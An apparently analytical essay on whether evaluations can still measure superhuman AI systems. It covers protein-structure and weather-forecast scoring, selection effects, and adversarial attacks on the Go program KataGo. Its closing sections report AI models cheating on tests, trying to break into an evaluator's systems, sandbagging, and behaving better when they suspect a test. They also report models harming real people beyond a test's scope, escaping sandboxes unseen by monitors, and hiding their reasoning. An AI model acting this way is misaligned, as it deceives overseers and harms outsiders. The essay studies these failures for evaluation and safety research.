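Scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022, then hardly changed in the 2024 round, CASP16, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out in the meantime. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think predictions for most proteins already agree with the laboratory structures as closely as experimental uncertainty allows.

Suppose the laboratory's positions are off by 0.5 ångströms, and those errors are independent of the prediction's errors. A prediction that is off by 0.1 will then appear to be off by about 0.51, the square root of 0.5² + 0.1². A prediction that is off by only 0.05 will appear to be off by about 0.50. With only a few dozen proteins per contest, assessors could easily miss the improvement.

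CASP16 could also no longer separate most teams on most single proteins. In CASP's *groups analysis*, the top four entries had average scores between 87.1 and 87.6. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined nine measures of quality and compared the teams on 1,000 random resamplings of the proteins. Three entries, all from the Yang lab, still came out significantly ahead of the rest. Once scores on ordinary cases are near the ceiling, rare failures provide most of the remaining information about which system is better. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that one of the Yang lab's three entries beat AlphaFold 3 largely because it had fewer bad failures.

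Some disagreements between predictions and laboratory structures may be the laboratory's fault. Yuan and colleagues found that predictions agreed less well with poor-quality laboratory structures. In one case, predictions frequently showed a spiral where the experiment had found a flexible loop, and the assessors suspect that the protein may take both forms. For three other structures, an assessor compared both the prediction and the laboratory's model with the raw microscope data used to build that model, and suggested possible corrections to it.

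A high score also applies only to the kinds of protein in the contest. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* advises caution about truly novel proteins, because prediction has succeeded mainly on proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure.

CASP still separates good methods from bad ones on harder problems. In 2024, predictions of how several proteins fit together were good but probably not yet as accurate as experiments. Nearly all predictions of RNA structures were poor unless teams had a similar structure to work from. The organisers built the 2026 round, CASP17, around such weaknesses, including predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. At first, they also withheld the number of copies of each protein in a complex.

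Teams met in Rome at the end of November 2026 to discuss the results of an international protein structure prediction competition. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. First place doesn't show how large the winner's lead was. On single proteins in particular, the lead may be smaller than the error in the laboratory structures.

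### Tomorrow's temperature

Human judgment stopped being the main standard for weather forecasts decades ago because forecasters have long used computers. Machine-learned forecasts are judged by whether they beat the best physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both kinds of system. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was trained on records of past weather and has issued regular forecasts since February 2025.

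ECMWF scores both systems by comparing their forecasts with the weather that follows. If a system forecasts 12 degrees for Reading on Friday and a thermometer there measures 11, the error is 1 degree. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error over many places and days. Squaring gives large errors more weight than small ones.

Some forecasts consist of many slightly different runs, which show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF scores these with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities. Lower scores are better. For every possible threshold, such as "below 10.5 degrees", the method squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, then adds up the results. If half the runs predict 10 degrees and half predict 12, and the temperature is 11, the score is 0.5 degrees. A single forecast of 12 would score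 1.

Weather forecasting systems, like forecasters of political events, must be tested on the same cases for a comparison to be fair. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, reports that temperature forecasts made five days ahead are typically off by 2.7 degrees in the American Midwest and 4.7 degrees in Siberia. A mediocre system tested in the Midwest could easily look better than an excellent one tested in Siberia.

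Evaluators also have to decide what to compare the forecast with. One choice is ECMWF's "analysis", its best reconstruction of the whole atmosphere at a given moment. But the analysis depends partly on the IFS, and AIFS learned from such analyses, so the comparison is not fully independent of either system. Weather station readings are more independent, but a thermometer measures one spot while the forecast describes a whole grid square, and at short range that mismatch can cause most of the measured error.

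The mismatch resembles CASP's laboratory errors but does less harm. Both systems are scored against the same thermometers, so much of the mismatch cancels out in the comparison. Thousands of stations also report every day, which lets ECMWF detect differences too small to see in a few dozen cases.

### Where the learned forecasts win and lose

Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS beats the IFS on most measures, typically with errors 5 to 15% lower over the medium range. For rain, AIFS gains between half a day and a day of lead time, so its six-day forecast can be about as good as the IFS's five-day forecast.

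According to Haiden, the switch to machine learning improved forecasts of air temperature near the ground by 10 to 15%. IFS forecasts of the same quantity have improved by about 1% a year on average, so the gain from the switch equalled at least ten years of ordinary progress.

The scores also show that AIFS is less accurate than the IFS in mountainous areas. It places tropical cyclones much more accurately but tends to make them too weak. Part of the reason may be its coarser grid, with squares 31 kilometres across compared with 9 for the IFS, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The way such models learn may also contribute.

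A model that learns by reducing its squared error tends to blur and weaken storms whose position is uncertain. Suppose a storm will add 20 metres per second to the wind in one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time and otherwise wrong by 20 in both towns, so its squared errors add up to 400 on average. A forecast that adds 10 in each town is always wrong by 10 in both, for a total of 200. The second forecast has half the squared error, although it describes a storm that will never happen. ECMWF noticed this weakening because it scores the intensity of cyclones separately from their position.

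Regular scoring can also reveal declines. ECMWF's technical advisers noted in October 2025 that AIFS and several other machine-learned systems had become slightly less accurate over the previous year.

The systems keep changing, and each new version can be scored against the observations. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes an upgrade that adds ocean waves and more of the stratosphere. On 4 December 2026, Snell announced in *AIFS-SUBS* that ECMWF had begun experimental machine-learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Scoring those will take longer, because the result of a six-week forecast isn't known for six weeks and a year contains fewer than nine separate six-week periods.

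### What the three cases have in common

Chess and Go, protein structure and weather share five features that made the measurement possible:

- **A fixed goal.** Checkmate meant the same thing after engines surpassed grandmasters as it had before.
- **A result from outside.** The rules of a game, a microscope or a thermometer supplied the answer. They could be imprecise, but they didn't get worse as the systems got better.
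- **Many repetitions.** Engines play thousands of games and the weather changes every day. CASP has the fewest cases, and it was also the first to have trouble separating the leaders.
- **Cheap failures.** A lost game or a badly folded protein hurts nobody, whereas driverless cars have to earn their record on public roads. A missed storm can kill, but ECMWF could score AIFS against the weather while people still relied on the IFS.
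- **No interest in the score.** Training may have pushed AIFS towards blurred storms, but AIFS had no plan to look better or worse than it was. AlphaGo tried to win its games, not to influence what people concluded from them.

These features support the optimistic argument that being surpassed isn't enough, by itself, to make evaluation fail. Chess ratings became more precise after engines passed the world champion, whereas someone who held the breakdown thesis in 1990 should have expected them to lose their meaning. Experts did misjudge superhuman output, as with move 37, but this didn't affect the measurement, which had never depended on their opinions.

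Some tests stopped being useful as the systems improved. Human opponents could no longer help rank engines, balanced openings produced too many draws, and predicting the structures of single proteins no longer distinguished the best teams. Each time, people found a replacement without being as skilled as the systems. The testers who chose unbalanced openings could not have beaten the engines, and the organisers of CASP17 didn't need to be able to predict how an antibody binds to set that as a problem.

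The argument also applies outside these three fields, because evaluators can choose where to test a system, and a general-purpose AI system probably uses some of the same abilities on tasks that are easy to score as on tasks that are not. If so, its record on forecasts, proofs and experiments is evidence about its advice on matters where no result will ever show whether it was right. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the well-measured cases are typical. But on this view, anyone who predicts that evaluation will fail for a particular system has to say which of the five features is missing and why people could not supply it.

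## Is the record of well-measured superhuman systems a fair sample?

Chess, protein structure and weather are not a random sample of tasks. If developers build, notice and use superhuman systems mostly where good measures of performance exist, then a list of known superhuman systems will consist mainly of well-measured ones, even if measurement usually fails elsewhere. This would be a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the property we are studying affects which cases we observe.

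### Three filters

Some of the selection happens during development, because systems become superhuman soonest where developers can train them against a reliable score that is easy to compute, as Wei's claim about verifiable tasks would predict. Go programs learned from the results of their own games, AlphaFold 2 from published laboratory structures, and AIFS from records of past weather. Each was trained and tested on much the same kind of data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where developers of language models can train against automatic checks: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with answers in a database, and games. Many of the superhuman systems we know about may therefore exist because their performance could be measured well, so their record is weak evidence about systems that become superhuman in some other way.

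Recognition also filters the record, because a system counts as superhuman only once somebody has measured it as such. Manheim points out that a grandmaster who only played against a chess engine might not be able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly better. Games between engines settled the question, and by Manheim's account they show that engines took about a decade after Deep Blue to become wildly better than the best people. In a field with no equivalent of those games, a decade of such improvement could go unnoticed. Wentworth saw a similar gap in lists of confirmed software flaws, which can't include the flaws that people failed to confirm.

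People also choose tasks that are easy to judge. Huyen observes that the most common business uses of AI are those with clear criteria, such as recommending products, detecting fraud and writing code. This makes sense for a business, but Huyen suspects that companies dismiss valuable uses because they can't easily evaluate them. Similarly, experiments on scalable oversight need known answers, so most use tasks that somebody could already mark.

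### A hundred domains

Suppose AI systems are superhuman in 100 domains, 20 of which have a reliable score, and people recognise superhuman performance in 90% of those 20 and 5% of the other 80. The record would hold 18 cases from the scored domains and 4 from the rest, so 82% of the known cases would come from a fifth of the domains. The other 78 superhuman systems would go unnoticed.

Someone who studied only the record would find that evaluation had worked in all 22 cases, because the record excludes cases where it failed. Scored and unscored domains would both show a success rate of 100%, although the true rates are 90% and 5%. Collecting more cases in the same way would not reveal the difference.

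The record doesn't show which filter produced it, either. Suppose instead that people recognise every superhuman system, but developers have built them in only 18 of the scored domains and 4 of the others. The record would look the same, but nobody would have missed a superhuman system, because none exist in the remaining 78 domains. So evaluation has already failed in most domains if the filter is recognition, but hasn't yet been tested in most of them if the filter is building.

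Even if the selection objection is right, chess still refutes the breakdown thesis as a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough, however it was chosen.

It is much harder to defend the inference that evaluation will probably work in the next case because it kept working in the cases we know. Under the optimistic argument, anyone who expects failure has to name a missing feature, such as a fixed goal or a result from outside. But if most domains have no reliable score, failure may be the normal case, and the optimist should have to show that the features are present. They are still worth checking for, although the list of features also came from successes, and the score missed something serious in at least one domain that has all of them.

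### A blind spot in Go

That domain is Go, where the program that beat KataGo by leading it into blunders came from a deliberate search for weaknesses. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained their attacker on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its reply to a move, but had no access to the network's internals. It played early, weak versions first, then stronger ones, then ones that searched further ahead.

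The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule that blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

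More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, which is enough to beat the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at a million steps and 72% of 50 games at ten million, when a move can take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

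The attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it comfortably, according to *Human games*, the project's own record. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring strategy without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo-based bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a top human player beat practically anyone.

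A novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat novices. A rating system cannot represent this circle because it puts all players in a single order.

### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games in one test against a later version of KataGo. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 search steps.

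*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. One of these alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended program. The table shows how often these attackers won when the defenders made 65,536 search steps per move.

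| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

All three of these attackers used some form of the ring. The variations look minor to people, who handle them all easily, but a program that had learned to resist one kind of ring often lost to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In positions where a rule against repetition mattered, KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of its games against a December 2023 version making 512 search steps, but did less well when KataGo searched further.

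### Right on average

KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these defences, attributes the weakness to the program's training. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets too few examples to learn how they work, and what it learns about ordinary groups of stones doesn't carry over well enough.

The rarity of these rings also explains why KataGo's rating didn't reveal the weakness. Suppose a ring forms by chance in one ordinary game in 10,000 and always costs KataGo the game. A test of 1,000 games would have about a 90% chance of containing no ring. Even in a much larger test, these defeats would lower a 400-point rating lead by only about a fifth of a point. But an opponent who knows about the ring can try to create one in every game.

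Both descriptions of KataGo are correct. Its rating estimates how it will do against the kind of opponent it has met, but is almost no help in predicting how it will do against an opponent looking for its worst mistake. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

A match in July 2026 fits the view that KataGo's ordinary play is as strong as its reputation, or nearly so. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start in the deciding game, worth about 18 points by the computer's estimate, and won by 11.5. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin's win was narrow even with these advantages, whereas Pelrine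 beat a different version of KataGo after giving it nine stones, though three games are too few to measure the gap precisely.

Evaluators can also measure worst-case performance if they actively search for failures. Tseng and colleagues measure, among other things, how much computing power it takes to train a winning attacker. By this measure, the defences helped somewhat. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence at 512 search steps, but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. But as with flaws in code, failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that none exists.

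Go also made it easier to search for weaknesses. The researchers had their own copy of KataGo, could play it as often as they liked, and knew at the end of each game who had won. A similar weakness would be much harder to find in a system that gives legal or medical advice, because the people looking for it might not recognise a failure when they caused one.

### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

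The building filter matters less if skills that models learn on checkable tasks carry over to others. Superhuman ability would then spread into domains with no score, but a system's results in scored domains would be better evidence of its ability in the rest.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to transfer their gains to other areas. To find out why, they trained two versions of one model on mathematics. One version learned by copying a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer.

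Both versions improved at mathematics, but only reinforcement raised average scores on both other kinds of task. The average rose from 30 to 51 on other reasoning tasks, such as programming and medical questions, and from 46 to 53 on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Copying solutions lowered the latter average to 29 or less. These results suggest that the kind of training matters as much as the subject. But Huan and colleagues scored all these tasks automatically, so the experiment shows only that gains can carry over from one checkable task to another.

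Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to the question here. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another answered open-ended requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its replies. The table gives their results in per cent. The conversation scores are win rates against other models' replies, as decided by an AI judge.

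| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics helped with conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a wide range of subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which didn't close the gap. The model trained on open-ended requests, however, did almost as well at mathematics as the one trained on mathematics, even though it was never given a correct answer.

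The conversation scores may overstate how much the models improved. When Yin and colleagues replaced the AI judge with a newer one, AlpacaEval 2 scores fell to 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics and 21.9 for the one trained on open-ended requests. The order stayed the same, but both judges may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. If so, some of the gap between the two models comes from training on what the judges favor rather than from better answers. This doesn't explain why training on mathematics improved conversation at all, although the untrained model was so poor at conversation that some of the gain may have been easy to get.

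Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and neither tested anything close to superhuman ability. Based on their results so far, ability most likely carries over in part from tasks with scores to tasks without them, so evaluators can't count on superhuman ability staying confined to scored tasks.

### Is the record getting fairer?

One reply to the selection objection is that general-purpose models now do well on many tasks for which nobody built a score. This is probably true, and people sometimes notice good performance before any valid test measures it. Physicists who used AI in their research described the models as much more capable than their CritPt scores indicated, and when Ansari and colleagues audited that benchmark, they found that the physicists were closer to the truth. But those physicists could follow the work they were praising. When users can't, their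 judgment that a model does well may mean only that they like its answers.

Developers are also creating scores for more domains. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a way to automatically make tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, each with a program that checks the result. The program has to return 0 for the computer's starting state and 1 for a reference state in which the task is complete. These tests can miss a faulty program. If the task is to rename a file, a program that looks only for the new name passes both tests, but it would also accept an empty file with that name. A separate stage therefore tests whether each program matches the instruction, and repairs it if not.

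*RLPR* (2025) extends training to general questions whose answers no program can check. It rewards a model's reasoning according to the probability the model then assigns to a reference answer. Someone still has to supply that answer, so the method doesn't work for questions nobody can answer.

New scores help people recognise more superhuman systems, but they don't make the record more typical. If 10 of the 80 unscored domains in the example acquired a reliable score, people would recognise 27 cases in scored domains and 3 or 4 in the rest. They would miss about 70 systems instead of 78, but scored domains would supply 89% of the known cases, up from 82%.

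The most informative cases are domains where people relied on reputation before anyone measured performance. This was true of political forecasting until Tetlock began to compare experts' predictions with events, and of AI tutoring until the randomised trials of 2026. Both turned out to be measurable, which counts against the idea that unmeasured domains can't be measured. The results also showed that reputation is a poor substitute for measurement, since amateurs outperformed credentialed analysts and an AI tutor lowered grades. Still, the domains people measure next are likely to be the easiest to measure of those that remain.

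### Choosing the domains in advance

A fair test would fix the list of tasks before anyone knew whether they could be scored. Researchers could draw 100 tasks at random from a national survey of occupations, or from a log of what people ask AI systems to do, and publish the list. For each task, an independent team would get the same budget and a deadline to design an evaluation. If a team gave up, its task would count as a failure, because leaving that task out would bring back the selection effect.

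The researchers would then need to check whether each evaluation worked. They could give the team outputs from two versions of a system, one of which they had secretly made worse by cutting its computing time or withholding some of its sources, and see whether the evaluation ranked the versions correctly. The evaluators should be less skilled than the system they judge, as they would be with a superhuman system, and experts should confirm that the weakened version really is worse. A second team should look for failures, as the Go researchers did, because an evaluation can rank systems correctly and still miss a failure like the one found in Go.

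If the evaluations worked for 22 of the 100 tasks, the true share would probably be between about 14% and 31%. If they worked for 80, the selection objection would be much weaker. Nobody seems to have run such a test. Like the sandwiching experiments, it would cover only tasks that some expert can judge.

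## Do these methods work on systems that try to mislead their evaluators?

A trial on randomly chosen tasks would still assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Chess engines do, because they search for the best move whether or not anyone is recording their rating. A general-purpose model may infer from its instructions and the other material evaluators give it that it is being tested, and could then behave differently.

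A model can mislead its evaluators without planning to. If training rewards good behaviour in settings that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those settings.

### Lower and upper bounds

A success gives a lower bound on a system's ability, which is a level that the system certainly reaches. If a model writes a working compiler, we know it can write one, even if it fails on later attempts. An upper bound is a level that the system certainly doesn't exceed.

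Evaluators have to check that a model's success was genuine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. In one cybersecurity test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

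A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or tools, or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's findings up to that January: some models could sandbag when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet of models doing it spontaneously. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

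Even a modest chance of sandbagging makes failures much less informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and that if it can, it would succeed in 90% of honest attempts. One failure lowers the chance that it has the ability to about 9%, and ten make the chance negligible. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would deliberately fail every time. One failure then leaves a 22% chance that it has the ability, and ten leave about 17%. More attempts can't lower that figure, because a model that always deliberately fails would fail those too.

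Upper bounds on a model's abilities are hard to get even without sandbagging. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and focus on poor measures of success. Such mistakes are evidence of a limit only if the model was trying to do well. In its November summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was again uncertain but thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

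Safety cases often need an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as one limitation of this argument that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Asking a model what it can do doesn't solve the problem. Mahran shows that tests can refute a model's false claim that it can draw a distinction, but not its false denial. Evaluators can't treat poor results as a sign of concealment either. In Mahran's theory, a detector that did so would flag every weak model that wasn't hiding anything, and would miss a model stronger than the evaluator that pretended to be its equal. Tests of such a detector should therefore include some models that really are weak.

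### What noticing a test shows

The undercover passengers in Athens could measure drivers' honesty because the drivers took them for ordinary customers. AI evaluators are losing that advantage. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Claude Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

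AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or behaving differently. The 96% figure also needs to be compared with how often the model considers this in ordinary use. If the rates were the same, the thought wouldn't help the model tell a test from real work. If the thought rarely came up in ordinary use, it would be a good sign of a test, and the model could use it to behave differently in tests.

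Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognize. AISI built a simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often there than in the standard tool it was based on. AISI also ran the simulation with tasks based on its staff's real use of a coding agent, partly to find out whether models were recognizing tests from the tasks themselves.

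An experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that noticing a test can change a model's behaviour a lot. On a task that offered a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), so the result is probably relevant to Mythos 5.2 too.

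The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line had seemed the most revealing change in earlier work, so other clues may matter less. Still, a developer who ran only the labelled version would have underestimated cheating in the unlabelled one by a factor of about five.

Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor even without the line. Better training may explain that, or the new model may have recognised the test without a label. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test.

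Models can also behave worse when they think a situation isn't real. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July 2026, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

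In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

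Good behaviour in a test deserves more caution. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't think the results provided much evidence about its alignment.

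### Which methods still work?

Machine-checked proofs depend least on the prover's motives, because a persuasive but invalid proof still fails the check. However, people have to read the formal statement with more suspicion if an AI system wrote it. A proof gives only a lower bound on ability. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems on FrontierMath Erdős, which shows that it can solve those two whatever its motives were, but its failure on the other 66 shows a limit only if it tried to solve them.

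Outcome records reliably show what a system has done, but may not predict what it will do in new situations. The 3/n rule assumes that every use carries the same chance of harm. If an AI agent pays 10,000 small invoices without stealing, it probably steals from fewer than 3 in 10,000 small invoices. But its record on small invoices doesn't limit the chance that it will steal when it first controls the company's entire savings. An honest agent and one that was waiting for a larger sum would have the same record up to that point.

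Forecasting scores have a similar weakness. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its honest probabilities, but this encourages honesty only if the forecaster wants a good score. One deliberately false forecast among 1,000 can worsen the average by at most 0.001, even if it concerns something as important as whether a war will start.

Scoring everyday work removes one difficulty, because it will expose a system that behaves well only in tests. But a system may still react to monitoring. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

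AI assistance works only if the assistants don't make the same mistakes or mislead people in the same way. In a debate, for example, if two copies of a model both aim to make the judge accept the same falsehood, neither has an incentive to expose it. A model from another developer may be less likely to share that aim, but it may not be capable enough to detect the deception.

The UK institute's recent tests suggest monitoring is getting harder. Researchers asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught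 nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

A monitor that also read the model's reasoning might have caught more, but models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

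Evaluators can still learn a lot by comparing several sources of information that the system doesn't fully control. Mahran proves that if a model controls only one source, such as its written reasoning, and the evaluator checks that the sources agree, the model can hide only what none of the other sources record. If the model writes that it left a file alone but the computer's log shows that it deleted it, the contradiction is evidence that something is wrong.

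Splitting a judgment into parts works if the harm lies in a part that somebody can check. It can fail if the harm is spread over many parts that each look sound. Suppose a cost estimate is the product of ten numbers, each 5% too high. A reviewer might accept every number, but the estimate would be about 63% too high (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Honest errors would usually go in both directions and partly cancel out, but a misleading system could make them all favour the same conclusion. Someone therefore has to look at the errors together, and even then may not find the flaw, as happened with obfuscated arguments in human debates.

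### Evidence from training and from inside the model

One reason for optimism is that developers don't have to rely on a model's behaviour alone. They also control its training and can examine the calculations inside it.

Training can bring out an ability that a model hasn't shown. If a model fails a task but does well after very little training, it probably had most of the ability already. Mahran cites published findings that this general approach has recovered locked abilities, and that adding random noise to a model's internal settings can expose sandbagging. Noise normally makes a model worse, so a higher score suggests that the model had been holding back.

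Researchers can also look for signs that a model has noticed a test, even if it doesn't say so. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge rated each transcript from an automated behaviour audit on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

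Internal evidence is useful here because an evaluator who saw only the model's answers could easily miss this influence. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Test awareness could lead the model to hide bad behaviour, or to point out that the situation looks like a test.

To test whether the earlier Mythos Preview behaved differently when it recognised a test, researchers suppressed its internal signals associated with test awareness. According to akulakov's *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, the model's cooperation with misuse and its deceptive behaviour then rose slightly but consistently. This suggests that the model had behaved somewhat better because it recognised the tests, although suppressing those signals might also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning.

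Tools that read a model's internal states can also miss deception, because they may give the same reading for two states that differ in an important way. And if developers train models to produce reassuring readings, the models may learn to do that without becoming more honest. Developers can reduce this risk by using some of the readings only for evaluation, not for training.
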